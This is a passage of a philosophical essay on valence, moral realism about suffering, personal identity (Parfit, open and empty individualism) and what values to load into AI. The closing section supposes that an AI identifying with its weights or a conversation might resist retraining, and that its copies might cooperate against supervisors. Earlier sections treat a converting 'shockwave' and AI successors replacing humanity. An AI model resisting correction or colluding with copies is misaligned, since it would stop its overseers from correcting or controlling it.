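QRI also has to choose which mathematical object to use, since it acknowledges that infinitely many could encode the same experience, some more symmetrical than others. This resembles Johnson's objection about the popcorn, where everything depended on the choice of table. QRI prefers the object that requires the least translation from the physical facts, and Johnson suspects that eventually no translation will be needed. A functionalist could use the same criterion to rule out the popcorn, because its table is absurdly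 long.

Another reviewer objected that the theory goes straight from physics to feelings, skipping the chemistry, neuroscience and psychology in between. If physical symmetry were enough for happiness, a uniform rock would be happy. Johnson replied that symmetry is promising because it shows up at many scales, and so might connect the lowest level to the highest. He also insists that the theory is about the symmetry of an experience, and a rock may not have experiences. The second reply answers the objection about the rock, but the first rests on a hope that symmetry will turn out to link the levels the theory skips.

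### Is agony bad by its nature?

Pearce, a moral realist, thinks that if QRI built a reliable meter for pain, a high reading would give everyone a reason to act. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 episode, he said that even people who find slavery abhorrent can treat it as an open question whether slavery is bad. But nobody in agony can wonder whether the agony is bad, he argued, because its badness is part of what it feels like.

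Tomasik objected that this makes value depend on minds, which realists usually deny. Pearce replied that minds are part of the physical world. An experience of red exists only in a mind, but it is still an objective fact that someone is having it. Here they disagreed mainly about how to use the word "objective".

The harder step is from "agony is bad for me" to "my agony is bad, and you should care". Pearce thinks anyone who fails to take it is ignorant, because if they had full access to my agony, they would see that it is bad, just as I do. He gave the example of mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch when they see someone else being touched, and so cannot enjoy watching another person stub a toe.

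Perry asked Pearce to imagine a mind that was devoted to maximising suffering, including its own, and would never change its view. Pearce said he would struggle to conceive of an intelligence that valued its own despair. Cultures may prize endurance, and masochists may seek pain, but he thinks masochists are after the opioids their bodies release.

Tomasik could conceive of a creature that seeks its own suffering, unless suffering by definition includes a desire to avoid it. A brain might have one system that registers suffering and another that selects actions. People override the first when they go out into the cold for another reason. If the connection between the two systems were reversed, the creature would pursue whatever made it suffer. Tomasik said that nature contains no such creatures because evolution would never favour them. Pearce then agreed with him.

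When the idea came up again later, as a way of wiring one person's suffering to another's pleasure, Pearce called the result an epistemological limitation. This is a good reply to that version, because someone who feels pleasure when I am in agony has not experienced my agony. Tomasik then distinguished belief from motivation, since a psychopath may predict exactly how a victim will feel and still not care. Pearce answered that the psychopath fails to take in the victim's perspective, and that everyone fails in this way to some extent, for instance when they squander money their future selves will need. Tomasik suspected that Pearce was counting the right motivation as part of knowing the facts. If so, "anyone who really understood would care" is true by definition and would not persuade the psychopath.

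The separation of liking from wanting supports Tomasik's view here. Gómez Emilsson used it to argue that valence is real and does not depend on goals. But if a brain can feel pleasure without wanting more of it, perhaps another could feel agony without wanting it to stop. Pearce's argument requires the feeling and the motive to be inseparable, at least in a mind that sees clearly. He also relies on his view of the self to justify giving other people's pain the same weight as one's own.

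Tomasik thinks his concern for suffering is an emotion, though a deep one. Pearce found this troubling. He supports Manchester United and admits the choice is arbitrary, but he could not believe that opposing suffering is arbitrary in the same way. Tomasik said the two feel very different but are metaphysically the same. He added that if an objective moral truth required people to torture squirrels, he would ignore it.

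Johnson was more cautious than Pearce, telling Perry that valence can be real without anyone being obliged to maximise it. He personally thought it very important ethically, but called that "another leap". When Perry asked why pain should have a special status that the colour red lacks, Gómez Emilsson said he had "nothing terribly satisfying" to offer and fell back on Pearce's view. So even a perfect valence meter would not settle the 2018 dispute, since a sadist could use it as well as Tomasik, who wants to find suffering in order to prevent it.

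### What to load into an AI

This distinction is also why Tomasik thinks human values should be loaded into AI deliberately. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine with a pointless goal, could have a sophisticated model of human pleasure and pain. It would understand them in every sense he cares about, but it would keep making paperclips because nothing connected that knowledge to its motives. Its builders would have to make that connection, probably by training it on examples and perhaps by writing in some ethical rules by hand.

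Pearce disagrees that such a machine would understand value. He thinks digital computers feel nothing, so he calls it "invincibly ignorant." In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview thirty years after his book, he was astonished by generative AI and expected it soon to argue for abolishing suffering more convincingly than he can, but he denied that it would know what it was talking about. He also rejected the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, because he thought a mind that truly grasped agony would see that it is bad.

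For the machines people are building now, Pearce's view has much the same practical result as Tomasik's. Pearce said that an unfeeling superintelligence could fill the universe with bliss or misery and not know the difference. It could not discover the right goal on its own, so someone would have to supply one. Perry suggested that a machine that reliably did good without understanding it might still count as aligned. Pearce repeated that it would not understand what it was doing, but accepted that people could send out such machines to turn lifeless matter into bliss.

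If people have to supply the goal, they must decide whose values to use. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is for the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had got on better with each other, and then act where those wishes converge. Tomasik thought this a reasonable target for the sake of cooperation, although he would prefer an AI that followed his own values, since he finds some human values abhorrent. He doubted that the procedure has a unique answer, because the result would depend on details such as which ideas people meet first. Someone who meets utilitarianism when young may hold it for life, but might have held a morality of duties if they had met that first. In practice he expected something cruder, like a democracy in which the powerful have more votes.

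Pearce doubted that the wishes would converge. A hundred supporters of a hundred football teams cannot all have what they want, however well informed they are, but biotechnology could make them all happier whichever team wins. Tomasik agreed that this might ease some conflicts, but not those with people whose appetites have no limit. He included power-seekers in this group, along with classical utilitarians, who would always want more resources to create more happiness.

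Johnson's unity of value thesis, his alternative to Yudkowsky's tiny target, is another possible answer to the problem. He suggested listing a hundred things that humanity values and checking whether they all have positive valence in common. They may well, but the graduate's case shows that this would not be enough, because pleasure can accompany everything she values without being the reason she values it. *Principia Qualia* makes a more modest case against simply training AI on human behaviour, which is that people's values are fuzzy and inconsistent and a machine may learn the wrong lesson from them. Tomasik could accept that and still want the machine to learn a long list of values.

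### Hedonium and gradients of bliss

If pleasure is the only thing of value, the best use of the universe may be to turn it all into the hedonium that Perry asked Johnson about. Pearce thinks that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, implies this. A superintelligence with that goal would launch what he calls a utilitronium shockwave, which would spread outwards and convert everything it reached, including any happy civilisation.

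Theories that value the satisfaction of preferences have a similar problem. Perry imagined a shockwave of machines that want only to flip a bit back and forth. To him, this suggested that preferences matter only when they affect how someone feels. Tomasik accepted that a superintelligent machine's wish to flip a bit would carry significant weight, though perhaps not more than the wishes of seven billion people.

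Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who holds that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters, so he has no duty to launch the shockwave. His view raises the opposite problem, because the quickest way to end suffering would be to end life. He and Tomasik both reject doing so. Tomasik argued that an attempt would almost certainly fail and would turn people against the cause. Pearce would rather work with people who love life, and he proposes "gradients of intelligent bliss". If human experience now runs from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, genetic engineering might move the range to between +70 and +100. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, so they could still use their feelings as a guide, but their worst days would be better than our best. In the 2025 interview he cited Jo Cameron, a woman with an unusually high baseline mood, as a hint of what this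 might be like.

A classical utilitarian would call this civilisation suboptimal, because it could always be converted into something happier. Pearce suggested a compromise in which people keep their complicated lives in one small region and turn the rest of the accessible universe, which is lifeless, into bliss.

The Symmetry Theory of Valence gives a separate reason to be wary of hedonium. Gómez-Emilsson expects the most pleasant states to contain almost no information. Johnson noticed that making a system as symmetrical as possible sharply reduces its consciousness under integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's mathematical theory of how conscious a system is. If both are right, an AI that maximized symmetry might fill the universe with matter that feels very little. Pearce's gradients avoid this because they must carry information to be useful, but they stop short of the greatest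 pleasure the Symmetry Theory allows.

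## Personal identity: three views and what follows from each

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teleporter. When he presses a button, a scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell in it. The scanner sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip that Parfit got while shaving that morning. Parfit uses the case to ask whether he has travelled to Mars or died.

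Later in the story, a new scanner leaves Parfit alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks on a screen to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Now it is hard to believe that the replica is Parfit, because when Parfit pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Yet the machines made this replica the same way they made the first.

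Perry introduced his 2020 episode with the first half of this story. The answer also matters to Pearce's claim that one person's agony gives others a reason to act, which is easier to accept if the distinction between people is less deep than it seems.

### Three senses of identity

In the 2020 episode, the speakers used "identity" in three senses. The first, ontological identity, is what actually persists, if anything does. The second is the self-model, the information an organism uses to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Gómez Emilsson thought that even a bacterium has a simple one, because it has to account for its own size to move around. The third is the feeling of being a self, which can fail while the self-model keeps working. People with depersonalisation, a psychiatric disorder, may feel that they are only watching a human life, though they can still walk and talk.

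A self-model can be useful without being true. Gómez Emilsson guessed that an ant sees the other ants in its colony much as it sees itself, because most ants have no offspring and can pass on their genes only by helping the queen. Humans extend the self more weakly to their relatives, and then to a country or a race.

Pearce added the distinction between type and token. In Parfit's example, two white billiard balls are the same type but different tokens. If you paint one red, it changes type but stays the same token. The replica on Mars is certainly the same type of person as Parfit, and the puzzle is whether it is the same token.

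### Closed, empty and open individualism

The names of the three main views come from Daniel Kolak's *I Am You* (2004). Closed individualism is the common-sense view that each of us is a separate person who lasts from birth to death. Someone who believes in an immortal soul thinks the person survives death but is still separate from everyone else. Empty individualism is the view that no one persists in this way. In Gómez Emilsson's version, you exist only as a moment of experience, and the next moment is somebody else. Open individualism is the view that there is only one subject, who is everyone.

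In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit argued against the common-sense view by imagining a series of operations in which surgeons replace some of your cells with exact duplicates. If they replace 1 percent, the person who wakes up is clearly you, and if they replace all of them, the case is much like the teleporter. If "Will it be me?" must always have a yes-or-no answer, then at some point a few extra cells must make the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that point by experiment, because every patient would wake up believing he was you.

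In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit blocked the answer that the patient is you in every case by making the new cells increasingly like Greta Garbo's. By the end of the series, the surgeons have destroyed you and built a copy of Garbo, who is obviously not you. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases, the question of whether the patient is you is empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some people start one with the same name and rules. Once you know all this, there may be nothing further to discover about whether it is the same club.

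A believer in closed individualism can accept a sharp line that nobody could find, and Parfit granted that this is coherent. But something has to determine where the line falls. A soul could do that, though Parfit saw little evidence for souls. He concluded that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica, because both lack the deep fact that people think would make the future person them.

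Kolak classes Parfit as an empty individualist, but Parfit did not say that a person lasts only a moment. He thought people exist in roughly the way clubs do. The podcast's version of empty individualism goes further and treats each moment of experience as a separate entity. This claim depends on Pearce and Gómez Emilsson's views on binding.

Kolak also rejects closed individualism but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that none of the borders that seem to separate people, such as body, memory, space and time, has to be a boundary between persons. He uses this in the book's chapter *Identity borders* to show how open individualism could be true despite appearances.

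Kolak and Parfit disagree about a case in which surgeons divide your brain and put the halves into two new bodies. Parfit thought neither of the resulting people would be you, although the outcome would be about as good as ordinary survival. Kolak (2008) argues in *Room for a view* that the division does not destroy personal identity. If one person can live in two bodies that share no experiences, being unable to feel a stranger's toothache doesn't prove that you and the stranger are different people.

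Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, makes what seems to me the most damaging objection to open individualism. Even if no necessary and sufficient conditions distinguish one person from another, it does not follow that there is only one person. Two mountains may share a ridge with no exact point where one ends and the other begins, and there are still two mountains. Catterson uses the same reasoning against the idea that "person" is a folk term that applies to nothing real, so it also challenges the quick argument from Parfit's puzzles to empty individualism. Kolak needs a positive reason to think there is one subject, and it may be a mistake to count subjects at all.

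### Why feelings don't settle it

You probably feel that you are the same person who started reading this paragraph. Gómez Emilsson pointed out that evidence supports a theory only if it fits that theory better than its rivals, and this feeling fits all three views. If closed individualism is true, you feel like the same person because you are the same person. If empty individualism is true, each moment contains memories of earlier ones and so seems to continue them. If open individualism is true, there is only one subject, but it has only your memories while living your life.

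The feeling of oneness that some people have on psychedelics or in meditation is no better as evidence for the open view. Gómez Emilsson said that people often mistake a change in their sense of self for a discovery about what exists. He regards the sense of self as a "parameter" of the brain's model of the world, and doubts that any setting represents the truth. Depersonalisation feels more like empty individualism, so if intense oneness proved the open view, depersonalisation would prove the empty one.

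In an essay published with Qualia Computing's *Candy Flipping Optimized*, the meditator Roger Thisdell describes how the mistake can happen. He stripped his sense of "I" down to a bare feeling of being a knower, and decided that this feeling must be exactly alike in every conscious being. He became overwhelmingly convinced that he was God. He later recognized that the profundity of the experience didn't make this true, and that he had inferred sameness of token from sameness of type. The inference was easy to make because he had lost his ordinary sense of time and space.

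An experience that two people actually shared would be more interesting than a feeling of sharing one. Pearce mentioned the Hogan sisters, conjoined twins whose thalami are connected by a bridge and who can share experiences to a limited extent. Even this would show only that two minds can overlap, not that all minds are one.

### Perry's dissent

Perry was not satisfied with any of the three views. In the 2019 episode, he said that calling everyone one consciousness is like saying "we're all one electromagnetism". He suggested that consciousness is a feature of the world that belongs to nobody. He wanted to reject all identity as ultimately arbitrary, while accepting that people need the idea to get through life.

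The next year he asked why agents should get special treatment when the universe had no agents for most of its history. He was drawn to the idea that only the smallest parts of the world really exist, so that an atom is just quarks arranged in a certain way. Gómez Emilsson replied that to predict how a molecule behaves, chemists have to consider all its electrons and nuclei at once, not just each atom and its neighbours. He thinks a moment of experience may be a real unit in a similar sense.

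But he also said that the ordinary equations of quantum physics still govern the whole molecule. Perry could therefore accept the chemistry and say that the molecule is just a convenient unit for calculation. This is harder to say of pain, because if pain is happening, there seems to be a fact about which other feelings occur together with it, even if they have no separate owner. Perry's view is most plausible as a denial that experiences have owners. By 2020 he was describing himself, a little tentatively, as an empty individualist.

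### A year of life for a copy

Gómez Emilsson used another case to show that the choice of view affects decisions. He asked whether someone who wants to be as happy as possible would trade a year of their life for a complete copy of themselves.

A selfish closed individualist should refuse, because the copy is another person and the lost year is her own. For an open individualist, the copy's happiness is hers too, so she should accept if the copy can expect more than a year's worth of happiness. An empty individualist will live neither the lost year nor the copy's life, so she has no selfish reason to accept or refuse. She may still care about the people who would live them.

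Parfit thought that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. The copy has that continuity, so on his view you should care about the copy much as you care about your own future, whether or not you call it "me".

Perry thought an agent would choose better if identity played no part in its ethics. It could just ask which option contains more happiness, and would agree with the open individualist. Gómez Emilsson wondered whether anyone could start from such an impartial position. He suspected people care about themselves first, then widen their concern as they revise their idea of what they are.

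### Wider concern and the weight of suffering

Both men hoped that a different view of the self would make people care more about strangers and animals. An open individualist has to think of the pigs in factory farms as herself. Perry said he was moved by the thought of dying and waking up as a cow ten billion times, though he acknowledged that this might be irrational. The thought does seem to require a self that moves from body to body, which empty individualism rules out.

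Changing your view of identity is neither sufficient nor necessary for concern for others. Gómez Emilsson noted that an open individualist who thinks only sophisticated minds are conscious will still ignore pigs, and plenty of people who believe in separate selves give money to strangers. Empty individualism could even reduce concern for your own future, because it implies that the person who lives through your old age won't be you.

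Pearce thought our ordinary fictions about identity were in one sense deeply immoral, although life would be unlivable without them. His example was the execution of a murderer for a crime committed twenty years earlier. He called this scapegoating, because the man who died was only the killer's "namesake". This applies the empty view consistently, but the same reasoning would cancel debts and promises. Anyone who wants to keep those needs some relation between earlier and later selves that makes the later self responsible for what the earlier one did, and Parfit's continuity is an obvious candidate.

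Gómez Emilsson also suggested that which view is true affects how much weight to give suffering. If empty individualism is true, a moment of agony is the whole existence of whoever has it, so nothing that happens later can compensate them. He thought this strengthened the case for negative utilitarianism, especially if all times are equally real, so that the agony is a permanent part of the world. If open individualism is true, the one who suffers also enjoys everything good that ever happens, and might accept some terrible pain in exchange for a vast and happy future. He admitted that this would sound insane to someone having a cluster headache.

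The first half of the argument needs an extra premise. On the empty view, a moment of bliss is also somebody's whole existence, so the view favours preventing suffering only if one being's happiness cannot compensate for another's pain. The second half is more worrying, because open individualism removes the moral difference most people see between going to the dentist for your own benefit and hurting someone else for your benefit. It encourages kindness to pigs, but it could just as easily excuse sacrificing a minority.

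### Free riders

Open individualism could make cooperation easier, because people who regard each other as the same being have little reason to cheat. Gómez Emilsson thought it might serve as a Schelling point, a solution people can settle on because each expects the others to choose it. But people who only pretend to believe it could exploit those who do.

Suppose ten people have 10 units each and can put them into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all ten. If everyone gives, each ends up with 20. If one person keeps his 10, the pot holds 90 and doubles to 180. Each person gets 18 back, so he ends up with 28 and the others with 18. An open individualist sees the total fall from 200 to 190 and has no reason to cheat, but a selfish closed individualist sees a gain of 8. If this goes on for many rounds, the cheat gets richer than everyone else and may be able to take over.

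Johnson said that open individualism leaves no way to punish free riders, which seems too strong. If the other nine exclude the cheat, they get 20 each again and he is left with 10. The total is still 190, but it rises to 200 if the threat of exclusion makes him contribute next time. Someone who believes that she and the cheat are the same person could still favour the threat for that reason.

The threat works only if the group can identify the cheat, and Gómez Emilsson's main worry was that it might not be able to. He warned that even a group that has bonded over MDMA or deep meditation may include people who fake the change of heart. He thought technology for detecting someone's sense of identity might help, but said he had yet to see a credible solution.

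Under empty individualism, a person's present self can free-ride on their future selves. Johnson asked why you should cooperate with your future self if that person isn't you. For example, someone who has another drink on Friday night gets the pleasure, while a different self gets the hangover on Saturday. Closed individualism helps people plan, which may be why evolution favoured it, but as Gómez Emilsson said, its usefulness does not make it true.

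*The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) expands this conflict into an account of ethics as a struggle between consciousness and "pure replicators". A pure replicator puts all its resources into surviving and copying itself, and doesn't care how it or anyone else feels. Genes are presumably pure replicators, but people are not, because they care about some experiences. Pure replicators have an evolutionary advantage because they use none of their resources to make the world better. Gómez-Emilsson feared that new technology could favour minds that are pure replicators, even if their lives were miserable.

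The essay ranks this outlook above three others: that good must defeat evil, that the two must balance, and that some ways of living are wiser than others. The ranking will persuade only readers who accept the essay's seven starting assumptions, including qualia formalism and open or empty individualism. The warning about selection depends only on minds being able to differ in how much they care about wellbeing, and on the possibility that those that care less may sometimes spread faster.

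### Whom to build AI for

The same incentives appear in an arms race. A country that slows its AI work for safety is like someone who puts money in the pot, while a rival that keeps going benefits from that caution and may also win the race. Perry hoped weaker national identities would help, but if only one side loosens its identity, it may just become easier to exploit. Pearce wanted a democratically accountable world state with a monopoly on force, which would not depend on everyone changing their idea of the self.

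Individuals face a similar choice about their own futures. An upload made while the original person is alive repeats the second half of Parfit's story, with the copy in a computer instead of on Mars. Merging with an AI is closer to the Garbo series. Perry asked which parts of a person would have to remain. If Parfit is right, there may be no exact amount of replacement at which the person stops existing, though you could still ask what you would be sorry to lose.

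Perry saw little point in living forever, which he compared to bringing Windows 7 into the world of Windows 10. Gómez Emilsson and Pearce nevertheless supported cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Gómez Emilsson thought politicians might take the long term more seriously if they expected to be alive for it. Perry liked this argument, but he found the pursuit elitist and worried about old and powerful people never giving up their power.

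His own favourite future was the "Descendants" scenario from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which AI systems replace humanity but give it a graceful exit. People see them as worthy successors, much as parents are proud of a child who surpasses them. According to Perry, the scenario came fifth in a survey Tegmark ran after the book came out. Two utopias in which humans live alongside cyborgs and uploads did best, followed by scenarios with a protective AI god and an enslaved one.

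Perry blamed closed individualism for the result and predicted that a public education campaign about identity would change it. It might, but people can dislike the scenario for other reasons. They may want their children to have children, or doubt that the successors would feel anything. That doubt is serious even for someone who has given up the idea of a lasting self, because if Pearce is right about digital computers, the successors would not be conscious. Gómez Emilsson thought people would accept the scenario more easily if they could first try out being one of the successors.

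### What self would an AI have?

The situations in Parfit's puzzles, which are science fiction for humans, are routine for a language model. Many copies of its weights, the numbers fixed by training, can run at once. In Pearce's terms, the weights are a type and each running copy, or instance, is a token. A conversation is another candidate for the self, since different machines can produce successive replies from the same text. A user can also go back and ask for a different reply, which creates two continuations with the same past.

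If such a system were conscious, it would matter which of these was the subject. A million simultaneous conversations might involve one moral patient or a million, and closing a conversation might be a death or might matter very little. An empty individualist could treat each burst of processing as a separate subject. An open individualist would not care whose experiences they were, but would still need to know how many there were and how they felt. Parfit's club example suggests that some of these questions may be empty, but whether anything is suffering would not be an empty question.

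The system's own view of itself could matter even if it felt nothing. A system that wanted to survive and identified with its weights would have a reason to resist retraining. If it identified with a single conversation, it would have a reason to keep that conversation going. If all its copies regarded themselves as one agent, they might cooperate very well, including against the people supervising them.

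Gómez Emilsson expected a true superintelligence to keep revising its model of what it is and eventually get it right. He proposed "consciousness versus replicators" as the kind of ethics to build into an AI. An AI would not get that ethics from its model of itself, because, as he told Perry, two open individualists can agree about what exists and still disagree about what is valuable.
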